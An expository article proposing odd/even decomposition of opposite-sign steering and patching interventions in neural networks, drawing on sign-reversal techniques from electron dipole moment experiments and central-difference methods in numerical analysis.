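# Opposite-sign interventions for measuring causal effects inside neural networks

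## Interventions on activations and the two parts of a response

An opposite-sign intervention is a pair of changes, equal in size and opposite in direction, made to the same system from the same starting point. Comparing the two responses separates the part of the effect that reverses with the change from the part that keeps its sign. Physicists use such pairs to separate a signal from a disturbance, and numerical analysts use them to cancel error terms when estimating a derivative. The same method applies to artificial neural networks because anyone who has a network's weights can pause a computation, change the activations and let the rest run.

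Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, routinely make such alterations. They usually compare one altered run with one unaltered run. Some published studies also try the reverse alteration, but splitting the result into its two parts is not standard practice. Although the mathematics of the split is old, applying it in full to networks is a proposal.

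### Activations and the residual stream

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a vector. A transformer, the most common architecture for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers and ends with a score for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector that one component produces for a given input. For example, when a model processes "The Colosseum is in", the vector at the position of "in" after the twelfth layer is an activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in which this vector has 3,584 entries.

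The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In the Colosseum prompt, an early layer might add a vector at the position of "in" that carries the identity of the landmark, and a later layer might use that vector to raise the score for "Rome".

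Addition is linear, which makes the stream a convenient place to intervene, but the layers process the sum nonlinearly. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions using weights that depend on the stream, and a multi-layer perceptron, which applies a bent or curved function at every position. Layers also normalise the vector before using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) omits normalisation from its equations because, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear map with one overall scaling factor. An intervention that changes the vector's length also changes that factor, so normalisation can also make the response nonlinear.

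### The metric

Experimenters measure the effect of an intervention with a single number, called the metric. A common metric is the difference between two logits, which are the network's raw scores for tokens before conversion to probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", and the metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If those logits are 15 and 12, the difference is 3.

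Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes anything that raises both, such as the effect of a component that favours names in general. The logit difference is also a mostly linear function of the final residual stream, whereas probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to one logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They also warn that a logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. If a model strongly favours the wrong answer, damaging it can therefore look like an improvement.

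### Steering and patching

Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs. If h is the activation and v the steering vector, the rest of the network receives h + αv, where the signed multiplier α is the dose. A well-known example is the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the experimenter averages the residual stream over prompts that a model refuses and subtracts the average over matched prompts with which the model should comply. A positive dose pushes the model towards refusal, and a negative dose pushes it away. The dose means little without the vector's length, since doubling v and halving α gives the same intervention. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) lists the other choices that determine the direction: the two groups of examples, the token positions and the normalisation rule.

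Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Colosseum is in", which elicits the answer "Rome", and the corrupted prompt could be "The Louvre is in", which does not. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and saves one layer's output, then runs the clean prompt, replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers run. If the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" falls from 4 to 1, the layer's output contains information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The experimenter then repeats the procedure for the other layers.

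*Negative Before Positive* (2026) cites Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues (2022) for patching. It cites Turner and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023, for steering vectors. Sweeps over the dose came later. As late as 2026, *CBMAS* stated that no earlier work had systematically analysed steering as a continuous process across dose and depth.

Patching usually has no adjustable dose, but we can add one by writing the patched activation as h + α(h′ − h), where h is the original activation and h′ comes from the other run. Ordinary patching sets α = 1. Setting α = −1 gives a vector that neither prompt produced, on the opposite side of h from h′. Patching the clean activation into the corrupted run is a different experiment from setting α = −1, because the activations in the rest of the network also change.

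Shih and colleagues applied both patching and steering to the same prompts and used the same metric for each. In one task, a Llama model translated English to Spanish. The prompt contained ten translation examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might pair with "gato", and the metric was the log-probability of the target answer minus that of an alternative. As a reference, they patched in activations from the correctly ordered prompt at the eighth block and every later one, which raised the metric by 2.64 nats (units of natural logarithm). Patching the eighth block alone produced −0.015 of that gain, which is close to zero. Adding a steering vector there produced 0.824 of it, but the vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. When the vector was shortened to that typical length, it produced 0.017 of the gain.

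All of these figures compare an intervention with the untouched shuffled prompt, and none of the interventions is the negative of another. The 0.824 is a real effect, but it does not measure how much of that effect would reverse if the vector were negated.

### The odd part and the even part

Write y(α) for the metric at dose α, with the prompt, the layer, the token position and the weights all fixed, and y(0) for the metric with no intervention. The odd part of the response is half the difference between the two opposite doses:

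O(α) = [y(α) − y(−α)] / 2

The even part is their average, minus the starting value:

E(α) = [y(α) + y(−α)] / 2 − y(0)

Adding the two equations cancels the y(−α) terms and gives O(α) + E(α) = y(α) − y(0), the response to the positive dose. Subtracting O from E gives y(−α) − y(0), the response to the negative dose. Both results are algebraic, so they hold for doses of any size and for functions with jumps or corners. No other split into a reversing part and a non-reversing part adds up to the same response.

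For a smooth function, a Taylor series shows what each part contains. Near zero,

y(α) = y(0) + y′(0)α + y″(0)α²/2 + y‴(0)α³/6 + y⁗(0)α⁴/24 + …

Changing the sign of α flips the odd powers and leaves the even powers alone. So

O(α) = y′(0)α + y‴(0)α³/6 + …

E(α) = y″(0)α²/2 + y⁗(0)α⁴/24 + …

At small doses, the odd part is approximately the slope times the dose α, and the even part is approximately half the curvature times α². Dividing the odd part by α gives the central difference, a standard estimate of the derivative. At larger doses, higher powers of α also contribute. An even part of zero does not prove that the network responded linearly, because terms such as α³ contribute only to the odd part.

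Take a made-up response, y(α) = α − 0.4α², with y(0) = 0. At α = 1 the response is 0.6, and at α = −1 it is −1.4. The odd part is 1.0 and the even part is −0.4. An experimenter who tries only the positive dose gets 0.6, which is neither. The same function at other doses gives:

| Dose α | Response to +α | Response to −α | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
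| 1 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −5.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

In the last row, a one-sided test at 2.5 shows no effect because two large parts of the response happen to cancel. The opposite dose moves the metric by 5.

The split also applies to activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside each layer. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses it to classify them, and calls a function "even-linear" if its odd part is a straight line. The rectified linear unit, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, is even-linear. Its odd part is z/2 and its even part is |z|/2, so all of its nonlinearity is in the even part when the split is taken around zero.

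The response of such a unit also depends on its input before the intervention. If that input is 1, doses of up to 1 in either direction produce a linear response with no even part. A dose of 2 crosses the corner, so the output rises by 2 in one direction but falls by only 1 in the other, giving an odd part of 1.5 and an even part of 0.5. The balance between the odd and even parts therefore depends on the prompt and the dose, and is not a fixed property of the component.

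### Outside disturbances and nonlinear effects

In a laboratory, the part of a response that keeps its sign is often a nuisance. Suppose a physicist measures a small force by running a current forwards and then backwards through a coil. The force reverses with the current, but the effect of a slight tilt in the table stays the same. If the force contributes s and the tilt contributes b, the two readings are s + b and −s + b, and half their difference is s. Subtracting a reading taken with the current off would also remove the tilt in principle, but the table drifts between readings, and that drift would remain in the result. Physicists extend the reversal method to many switches at once in switch-parity analysis.

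When a network runs on a fixed prompt with fixed weights and deterministic arithmetic, the experimenter knows y(0) exactly and can reproduce it, so there is no unknown offset to cancel. If the metric depended linearly on the activation, the even part of the response would be zero. Apart from rounding, a nonzero even part comes from nonlinearity somewhere between the activation and the metric, so it belongs to the true effect of the intervention. Physicists are often right to discard the even part as noise, but doing so here would discard part of that effect.

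This argument requires that the metric be computed directly from the logits and that the positive and negative interventions differ only in sign. Sampling text from the model and having someone grade it reintroduces randomness, so some of the apparent even part may then be due to chance.

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026), a paper on world models (networks that predict how a scene responds to actions), gives a physical example of a real even effect. An object may fall over whichever side it is knocked from. A test that tracks only the signed response misses this effect completely, so the paper's method adds features that measure the size of the response regardless of direction. A steering study that relied on correlation alone would also miss even effects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), which looks for vectors that steer the opposite way to the concept they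 detect, measures consistency by the rank correlation between dose and behaviour. That suits its question, but on a symmetric set of doses a purely even response has a rank correlation of zero, however large it is.

A language model could plausibly behave like the falling object. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt the later layers, so that the logit difference falls whether the push is positive or negative. Without the negative dose, we can't tell whether this happened in the Llama experiment, but there is little reason to expect a linear response to a vector 26 times the natural length.

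The nonlinearity may also come from the metric. Suppose steering with dose α adds exactly α to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which starts at 2, and the experimenter reports the probability of "Mary" when these are the only two possible outputs. The probability starts at 0.881, rises to 0.953 at α = 1 and falls to 0.731 at α = −1, so its odd part is 0.111 and its even part is −0.039. The even part of the logit difference is zero, so the even part of the probability comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities. An even part in a probability is therefore weak evidence of curvature in the network unless the logit difference also has one.

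The odd part and the effect of a single intervention are different quantities. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge interpretability researchers to name their estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question) and the class of interventions that defines it. If the question is what a steering vector will do when deployed at a dose of 1, the estimand is y(1) − y(0), which is 0.6 in the worked example. Reporting the odd part, 1.0, would overstate that effect by two thirds. The odd part is the better measure of how far the metric follows the vector's direction, and defining it requires both the positive and negative doses.

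### The even-to-odd ratio

A simple measure of how lopsided a response is divides the size of one part by the size of the other:

R(α) = |E(α)| / |O(α)|

It is 0.4 for the worked example at α = 1. A value of 0 means the two doses had exactly opposite effects. Below 1, the two responses have opposite signs, which is what someone using a steering vector would want. At exactly 1, one of the doses did nothing. Above 1, both doses moved the metric in the same direction, so it would be wrong to say that the vector turns the behaviour up and down at that dose.

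The ratio depends on the dose, so a value reported without the dose is meaningless. For a smooth response with a nonzero slope, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to α while α is small. In the example, it is 0.4 times the dose. But a rectified linear unit that starts exactly at zero, where its response has a corner, has a ratio of 1 at every dose. The ratio is also unstable when the odd part is close to zero, and it doesn't show the sign of the even part, so it should be reported alongside O and E.

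Using R for steering and patching is a proposal, but a similar measure has been published in physics. *Characterisation of a multistable turbulent wake* (2026) fits a polynomial to the drift of a turbulent flow, which is the average rate at which the flow's state moves from each position. In that system the odd terms respect the left-right symmetry and the even terms break it. The measure of asymmetry squares the even terms and the odd terms separately, integrates each over the range from −1 to 1, and divides the even total by the sum of both. For α − 0.4α², the result is about 0.09. The measure always lies between 0 and 1, even when the odd part is zero, but computing it requires fitting a curve across a range of doses, whereas R requires only three runs.

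## How physics experiments separate signals by reversing a sign

### Reversing a current

A 0.001-ohm resistor carrying 10 milliamperes has 10 microvolts (µV) across it. Such a small voltage is hard to measure because the wiring adds other voltages. When the junctions between different metals in a circuit are at different temperatures, they generate a thermoelectric voltage, often a few microvolts. This voltage keeps its sign when the current reverses. If it adds 3 µV, the meter reads 13 µV and the experimenter overestimates the resistance by 30 per cent.

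When the current reverses, the resistor contributes −10 µV and the offset still contributes 3 µV, so the meter reads −7 µV. Half the difference between the two readings is the odd part, 10 µV, which is the resistor's voltage. Half their sum is the offset, 3 µV. The meter would also read 3 µV with the current off, so the even part of the change from that reading is zero.

This calculation assumes that the offset stays constant between readings. Suppose instead that the room is warming and the offset rises by 1 µV each time. With the current forwards, backwards and forwards again, the meter reads 13, −6 and 15 µV. The first two readings give 9.5 µV, which is too low. A weighted sum of all three removes the error:

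(V₁ − 2V₂ + V₃) / 4 = (13 + 12 + 15) / 4 = 10 µV

The three offsets can be written as b, b + d and b + 2d, where d is the drift between readings. The b terms cancel because the weights 1, −2 and 1 add to zero. The drift cancels because the second reading contributes −2d and the third contributes +2d. A drift that speeds up would not cancel completely. For example, if the third offset were 7 µV instead of 5 µV, the estimate would be 10.5 µV.

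### Common-mode rejection

A differential amplifier compares two voltages at the same moment, which leaves no time for drift. It has two inputs and amplifies the difference between them. Engineers call the voltage that both inputs share the common-mode voltage. A perfect amplifier would not respond to it at all, but the output of a real one is

V_out = A_d (V₁ − V₂) + A_c (V₁ + V₂) / 2

where A_d is the gain for the difference and A_c is the much smaller gain for the shared voltage. The common-mode rejection ratio is A_d / |A_c|. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, as 20 times its base-10 logarithm. At 100 decibels the ratio is 100,000, so a shared voltage of 1 volt produces the same output as a difference of 10 µV. That error would be as large as the resistor's entire signal.

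Experiments on networks largely avoid this problem, because a computer subtracts stored numbers with only rounding error.

### The electron's electric dipole moment

Physicists use sign reversal much more extensively in searches for the electron's electric dipole moment, a slight displacement of the electron's charge along its spin axis. *Measurement of the electron's electric dipole moment using YbF molecules* (Kara, Smallman and colleagues, 2012) explains that running time backwards would reverse the spin but leave the displacement unchanged. A nonzero dipole moment would therefore break time-reversal symmetry. The Standard Model of particle physics predicts a value below 10⁻³⁸ e cm, where e is the size of the electron's charge. Many proposed extensions predict values about ten billion times larger, which experiments could detect.

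If the electron had an electric dipole moment, an electric field would shift its energy, and reversing the field would reverse the sign of the shift. Experimenters use heavy molecules because the fields inside them are very strong. *Compact Actively-Shielded Magnetic Field Coil within Mu-Metal Shields* (Liu, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives an effective field of 78 billion volts per centimetre for thorium monoxide. A laboratory field of a few tens of volts per centimetre can turn the molecules round, which reverses the internal field.

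The measured quantity is the angle, or phase, through which the electron's spin turns as the molecule crosses the apparatus:

φ = (d E + μB) τ / ħ

Here d is the dipole moment, E the effective electric field, μ the molecule's magnetic moment, B the applied magnetic field, τ the time spent in the fields and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The magnetic term is much larger than the electric one, even in the weakest magnetic field a laboratory can reasonably produce. Reversing E and subtracting the two phases cancels the magnetic term and leaves 2dEτ/ħ. Reversing B instead leaves 2μBτ/ħ, which the experimenters use for calibration.

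### Switches and signed sums

Two fields are not the only things that an experimenter can reverse. A binary switch is any setting with two opposite states, which we can write as +1 and −1. With k switches there are 2ᵏ combinations, and measuring all of them allows the experimenter to separate 2ᵏ components. Baron, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Methods, Analysis, and the Treatment of Systematic Errors*, call these components switch-parity channels. The channel for a chosen set of switches a, b, … is

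Xᵃᵇ··· = (1/2ᵏ) Σ (Sₐ S_b …) X(S₁, …, S_k)

The sum includes the reading X from every combination of switch states, with a plus or minus sign given by the product of the chosen switches' states. The result contains only the part of X that changes sign when any one of the chosen switches flips and stays the same when any of the remaining switches flips.

Suppose two switches, E and B, each set the direction of a field to +1 or −1, and the reading equals 50 + 3E + 8B + EB. The last term is a weak signal that depends on whether the two fields point the same way.

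| E | B | Reading | Sign in the EB channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 62 | + |
| +1 | −1 | 44 | − |
| −1 | +1 | 54 | − |
| −1 | −1 | 40 | + |

The EB channel is (62 − 44 − 54 + 40) / 4 = 1, which is exactly the signal, even though the readings are about fifty times larger. Other patterns of signs applied to the same four readings give 3 for the E channel, 8 for the B channel and 50 for the overall average. Every reading contributes to every channel, so the other channels require no extra measurements. Signed sums would work the same way for switches applied to a prompt, such as exchanging two names, although this use is still a proposal.

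### The JILA experiment

Roussy, Caldwell and colleagues (2022) set the tightest limit so far in *A new bound on the electron's electric dipole moment*. At JILA, a research institute in Colorado, they trapped hafnium fluoride ions and compared two groups whose internal electric fields pointed in opposite directions. A dipole moment would shift the energies of the two groups in opposite directions, so they looked for the signal in the difference between them.

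Measuring both groups at once also allowed subtraction to remove most of the noise from the lasers. The lasers that created and detected the ions were unstable, which raised the noise in the ion counts to about three times the quantum limit. The same pulses acted on both groups, so the fluctuations were nearly the same in each. Subtraction worked only while the oscillating signals from the two groups were in step. The groups' magnetic moments differ by about one part in 230, so the signals drift out of step and return to it after about 230 oscillations. The team took data at the start and again at that later time.

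The experiment had three switches. One reversed the magnetic field relative to the rotating electric field, and another reversed the direction of rotation. The third changed the direction of the electric field at the moment of detection, which determined which side of the detector each group landed on. For each of the eight combinations, the team extracted the average of the groups' frequencies and the difference between them. It then used signed sums to convert these 16 numbers into 16 channels. A dipole moment would appear in the part of the frequency difference that changes sign with the magnetic field but not with the other two switches.

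To limit the effect of drift, the team recorded the first time point for all eight combinations before moving to the second. They also changed the order of the combinations every other block, where a block was one complete set of measurements. They added an unknown offset to the signal channel and removed it only after finishing the analysis, so that nobody could steer the result towards an expected value.

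After 1,370 blocks and about 620 hours of data, the result was (−1.3 ± 2.0 ± 0.6) × 10⁻³⁰ e cm, where the first uncertainty is statistical and the second systematic. This is consistent with zero and gives an upper limit of 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ e cm at 90 per cent confidence.

### The ACME experiment

The ACME collaboration, which uses a beam of thorium monoxide, can reverse the field on the electron in two ways. It can reverse the laboratory field E, which turns the molecules around, or leave E alone and tune a laser to select molecules that point the opposite way, a choice it labels N. The dipole signal changes sign with either switch, but not when the magnetic field B reverses.

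Having both switches matters because reversing the laboratory field can also reverse something else. Small leakage currents, for example, flow between the electric field plates and create a magnetic field that reverses with E. With only the E switch, that magnetic field could look like a dipole moment. Selecting oppositely oriented molecules leaves the leakage current as it was, so the N switch separates the two effects. Campbell, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *Advanced Cold Molecule Electron EDM*, list the channel in which each effect should appear, including these:

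| Source of the energy shift | Reverse N | Reverse E | Reverse B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray magnetic field | same | same | same |
| Applied magnetic field | same | same | reverses |
| Leakage currents | same | reverses | same |
| Stray magnetic field acting differently on the two orientations | reverses | same | same |
| Electron's dipole moment | reverses | reverses | same |

The first full measurement, reported in *Order of Magnitude Smaller Limit on the Electric Dipole Moment* (Baron, Campbell and colleagues, 2013), used eight switches. The experimenters changed N, E, B and a small rotation of the detection laser's polarisation within each block. Over longer periods they also swapped the leads to the electric field plates, exchanged the roles of two detection beams, rotated the polarisation of all the lasers and changed the molecular state used for detection. The dipole signal should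 keep its sign under these four slower switches, but many errors should not. For example, swapping the leads cancels errors from an offset voltage in the power supplies.

The experiment gave an upper limit of 8.7 × 10⁻²⁹ e cm, which the collaboration later revised to 9.3 × 10⁻²⁹ using a new estimate of the field inside the molecule. ACME's second version reduced the limit to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹, according to Physics World's *Smaller limit on electron's electric dipole moment puts supersymmetry in doubt*. JILA then lowered the limit by a factor of about 2.4.

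*Electric Dipole Moments as Precision Probes of CP-Violating Top-Quark Interactions in SMEFT* (September 2026) still gave JILA's limit as the world's best. A third version of ACME is in its final stages, according to the conference abstract *ACME III*, and its target sensitivity is about ten times that of JILA's experiment.

### Using the other channels as diagnostics

The dipole moment appears in one channel, and the other channels reveal faults in the apparatus. In an experiment on ytterbium fluoride, a group at Imperial College London switched nine settings, including the two fields, the laser frequency, and the strengths and frequencies of two radio pulses. This gave 512 combinations, and each six-minute block covered all of them eight times. *Prospects for the measurement of the electron electric dipole moment using YbF* (Sauer, Hudson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the group examined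 all 511 correlations other than the one that carried the signal.

If the experiment were perfect, only two of those 511 channels would differ from zero: the overall average and the response to a small magnetic step used for calibration. Kara and colleagues listed 17 others that differed from zero by more than four standard errors, and traced most of them to physical causes. The channel that reversed with the magnetic field revealed a leftover field of 136 picotesla. Another showed that one radio pulse was 1.2 kilohertz away from its ideal frequency. After each block, the group used several of these channels to adjust the apparatus, using the same data they were collecting to search for the dipole moment.

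The high threshold matters when someone searches hundreds of channels. If the noise followed a normal distribution, a search of 511 channels would produce about 23 results beyond two standard errors by chance, but only about 0.03 beyond four.

The dipole measurement can be correct even when a channel is nonzero. A setting can imitate the signal only if reversing the electric field changes the setting and that change alters the measured phase. Each of these effects has its own channel. In three of the 17 channels, the group found signs that a setting could affect the phase, but it found no sign that reversing the electric field changed any of those settings, so it left the three unexplained.

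They also recorded a battery and a short circuit as if they were detectors. Neither could respond to the molecules, so any correlation with a switch would have indicated a fault in the electronics or the analysis. All the channels from both were zero except the overall average.

### When a reversal is imperfect

A reversal is imperfect if the reversed setting differs from the original in something besides its sign. Suppose that an experimenter sets a field to +α and then −α, but a small stray field e adds to both. The actual values are α + e and −α + e, which are not exact opposites. If the response to a field x is ax + cx², half the difference between the two readings is

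aα + 2cαe

The first term is the true odd part. The second comes from the curved term, which would cancel if the reversal were exact. Part of an even effect therefore leaks into the measured odd part, in proportion to the size of the stray field. If a = 0, there is no true odd effect, but the measured odd part would still be nonzero. Unequal norms under +α and −α could cause a similar leak in a network.

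The ytterbium fluoride experiment had an error of this kind. Reversing the electric field of 10,000 volts per centimetre changed its strength by about 0.21 volts per centimetre, or 21 parts per million, where the first radio pulse was applied. The molecule's transition frequency depends on the field strength, so the change left the pulse about 60 hertz further from its ideal frequency. Each hertz changed the phase by about 283 billionths of a radian, so the phase changed by roughly 17 millionths of a radian each time the field reversed. A real dipole moment of about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ e cm would have produced the same change.

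Kara and colleagues corrected for this effect block by block. The average correction was 5.0 × 10⁻²⁸ e cm, nearly as large as the experiment's statistical uncertainty of 5.7 × 10⁻²⁸ e cm. To check the correction, they made the two field strengths much more unequal. The uncorrected dipole moment changed with the imbalance, but the corrected one did not.

Experimenters can also exaggerate an imperfection to set a limit on errors whose causes nobody has identified. Campbell and colleagues write the false signal as αX, where X is the size of the imperfection and α is the false signal per unit of X, not the dose. Experimenters measure α by making X large, then multiply α by the value of X in normal running. For the imbalance in the electric field, the Imperial group used a cautious value of α, 11 × 10⁻²⁸ e cm per volt per centimetre. They estimated a typical imbalance of 0.1 volts per centimetre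 across the apparatus, so the possible error was 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ e cm.

This method depends on knowing how the false signal grows with the imperfection. The Imperial group also tested the effect of voltages on the two electric field plates that were not centred on zero. This offset produced a false signal that depended on the frequency of a radio pulse, and raising the offset from about 100 to 1,000 volts only tripled that dependence. A straight line from the 1,000-volt result back to zero would have underestimated the effect at 100 volts by a factor of about three. Because the group did not know how the effect behaved at small offsets, they measured it again with no deliberate offset and used that measurement's uncertainty to set the possible error.

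In the 2013 ACME measurement, Baron and colleagues varied more than 40 parameters and found two that shifted the result measurably. One was a stray electric field that did not reverse with the applied field. It changed how closely the lasers matched the molecular transition, and this combined with uneven laser polarisation to produce a false signal. The team measured the stray field with microwaves, aligned the laser polarisation to make the experiment less sensitive to it, and corrected the result.

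At JILA, a magnetic field that did not reverse shifted the signal channel, but it shifted a diagnostic channel about 460 times as much. Roussy and colleagues calculated the smaller shift from the larger one. They had already reduced the field by adjusting the coils, so the average correction was only 0.09 microhertz, compared with a statistical uncertainty of 22.8 microhertz. This calculation relies on a known ratio between the two shifts, but distortion in the electric field could shift the diagnostic channel without shifting the signal. The team therefore increased that distortion about 250-fold to study its effect, and suppressed it during the actual measurement.

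Repeatedly reversing a magnetic field can itself create a stray field. Liu and colleagues report that in the second ACME experiment, the stray field rose from 50 microgauss to between 200 and 300, while the weakest applied field was only 700. They attribute about 100 microgauss of the stray field to the repeated reversals, which gradually magnetised the surrounding metal shields. The new coils for ACME's third version produce a much weaker field at the shields. In tests with a reversal every 30 seconds, the part of the field that did not reverse stayed below 10 microgauss for up to 17 hours.

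### When reversal isolates a signal

Suppose that each reading is the sum of a signal S and a disturbance D, and that either may depend on the sign of the setting. Half the difference between the two readings is

[S(+) − S(−)] / 2 + [D(+) − D(−)] / 2

This equals S(+) only if the signal is odd, the disturbance is even and the two settings are exact opposites.

If the signal is not odd, the subtraction removes part or all of it. For example, it would completely remove the heating of a resistor, because the current produces the same heat in both directions.

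If part of the disturbance also changes sign with the switch, the subtraction keeps that part. Another switch can help if the signal and the disturbance respond to it differently, as N does with leakage currents in the ACME experiment. If they respond in the same way to every available switch, no signed sum can separate them, and the experimenter must change something other than a sign. Campbell and colleagues point out that the dipole signal in thorium monoxide does not depend on the strength of the laboratory field once the field has fully aligned the molecules. An effect that grows with the field strength is therefore not a dipole moment, and in 2013 the ACME team took data at both 36 and 141 volts per centimetre.

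The reversal must be more accurate when the signal is small compared with everything else that responds to the setting. If the reversed current in the resistor example were 1 per cent too weak, the second reading would be −6.9 µV and the estimate 9.95 µV, an error of only half a per cent. In the ytterbium fluoride experiment, the effect of a mismatch of 21 parts per million could have been mistaken for a discovery in a more sensitive version of the apparatus.

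## Central differences and paired estimates in numerical computing

Numerical analysts use the same subtraction as physicists to estimate a function's derivative from its values at separate points. The error they remove comes from the function's own curvature rather than from an outside disturbance, and the same is true in a network running on a fixed prompt.

### One-sided and central differences

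The simplest estimate of a function's slope at x uses one step of size h:

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

A Taylor series gives its error. For a smooth function,

f(x ± h) = f(x) ± h f′(x) + h² f″(x)/2 ± h³ f‴(x)/6 + h⁴ f⁗(x)/24 ± …

With the plus signs, subtracting f(x) and dividing by h leaves

f′(x) + h f″(x)/2 + …

The first term is the slope and the second is the main error, which is of order h. Halving the step h therefore roughly halves the error.

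The central difference uses a step in each direction:

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h = f′(x) + h² f‴(x)/6 + …

The f″ terms are the same on both sides and cancel. The remaining error is of order h², so halving the step divides it by about four.

Adding the two values instead of subtracting them cancels the slope. The result is the second difference, which estimates the curvature:

[f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)] / h² = f″(x) + h² f⁗(x)/12 + …

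If f is the metric and h is the dose, the change in f from its value at zero dose has an odd part O(h) and an even part E(h). The central difference is O(h)/h and the second difference is 2E(h)/h². Both come from the same three runs, at doses −h, 0 and h. The one-sided estimate is [O(h) + E(h)]/h, so its error includes the whole even part.

The exponential function makes a convenient test, because its slope and curvature at zero are both exactly 1:

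| Step h | One-sided slope | Central slope | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0517 | 1.00167 | 1.00083 |
| 0.05 | 1.0254 | 1.00042 | 1.00021 |
| 0.01 | 1.0050 | 1.00002 | 1.00001 |

### A clean zero at a corner

These error formulas assume a smooth function. The absolute value |x| has a corner at zero, with a slope of −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so it has no derivative there. The central difference at zero is still (h − h)/(2h) = 0 for every step size h, so repeating the calculation with smaller steps might seem to confirm that the derivative is zero.

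The problem shows up in the second difference, which equals 2/h and so grows from 20 at a step of 0.1 to 200 at a step of 0.01. For a smooth function, it would approach a fixed number as the step shrinks. A rectified linear unit whose input starts at exactly zero behaves similarly. Its central difference is always 1/2, although its slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and its second difference is 1/h.

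### Truncation and rounding errors

The formulas so far suggest that a smaller step is always better. But computers round numbers, and the difference between two nearly equal numbers can consist mostly of rounding error. Suppose each computed value of f can be wrong by up to ε. In the worst case the two errors have opposite signs, so the numerator of the central difference is wrong by 2ε and the estimate is wrong by ε/h. Adding the truncation error, which comes from the dropped terms of the Taylor series, gives a total of about

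h² |f‴| / 6 + ε / h

The first term grows with the step and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h|f‴|/3 = ε/h², so the best step is

h = (3ε / |f‴|)^(1/3)

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive this result and the matching one for a one-sided estimate, whose error is at most about h|f″|/2 + 2ε/h and whose best step is 2√(ε/|f″|). For the second difference, the error is about h²|f⁗|/12 + 4ε/h², and the best step is (48ε/|f⁗|)^(1/4). (Their worked example prints 24 in place of 12, but the Taylor series gives 12.)

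If ε is one millionth and all the derivatives equal 1, the results are:

| Estimate | Best step | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided slope | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Central slope | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| Second difference | 0.083 | 0.0012 |

The central difference is about 19 times as accurate as the one-sided estimate, and it allows a step seven times as large. Estimating curvature requires an even larger step, because the rounding error grows as 1/h². The choice of step size matters more in language models because they usually run in low-precision arithmetic, which has a larger ε.

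The formula for the best step contains the third derivative, which an experimenter rarely knows. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a ratio from four values:

r = |f(x + 3h) − 3f(x + h) + 3f(x − h) − f(x − 3h)| / 8ε

The slope and all the even terms cancel, leaving a numerator of about 8h³|f‴|. So r is roughly h³|f‴|/ε, which equals 3 at the best step. Their algorithm accepts a step if r is between 1.5 and 6, lengthens it if r is lower and shortens it if r is higher. In tests on a cosine with noise levels from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, it chose steps close to the best one throughout. The method needs a reasonable value of ε. If the experimenter underestimates the noise, the algorithm will probably choose too small a step, and it may never find one it accepts.

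### Combining two step sizes

Measuring at two step sizes can remove the next error term as well. Lewis Fry Richardson described the idea in 1911, and it is now called Richardson extrapolation. Write C(h) for the central difference with step h. Its expansion contains only even powers:

C(h) = f′ + ah² + bh⁴ + …

C(h/2) = f′ + ah²/4 + bh⁴/16 + …

Multiplying the second line by 4 and subtracting the first cancels the h² terms and leaves three times the slope. So

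[4C(h/2) − C(h)] / 3 = f′ − bh⁴/4 + …

For the exponential function, C(0.1) is 1.0016675 and C(0.05) is 1.0004167. The combination is 0.9999998, and its error is about 2,000 times smaller than that of C(0.05). One scheme that Shi and colleagues tested, a four-point central difference, is the same combination with steps of h and 2h.

Extrapolation amplifies rounding error, which can reach 3ε/h instead of ε/h. It also fails when the larger step crosses a corner. For a rectified linear unit with an input of 1, a step of 1 gives the true slope, 1, but a step of 2 crosses the corner and gives 0.75. Richardson's formula combines these into 1.083, which is less accurate than the smaller step alone. Applying the formula to steering doses is a proposal, and an experimenter who tries it should check a third dose to see whether the error shrinks as h².

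### Paired estimates with random numbers

Opposite pairs also help when the quantity of interest is an average over random inputs. John Hammersley and Keith Morton introduced antithetic sampling in *A New Monte Carlo Technique: Antithetic Variates* (1956). Suppose Z is a random number whose distribution is symmetric about zero, and we want the average of g(Z). Instead of drawing two independent values, we draw one value and use both Z and −Z:

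[g(Z) + g(−Z)] / 2

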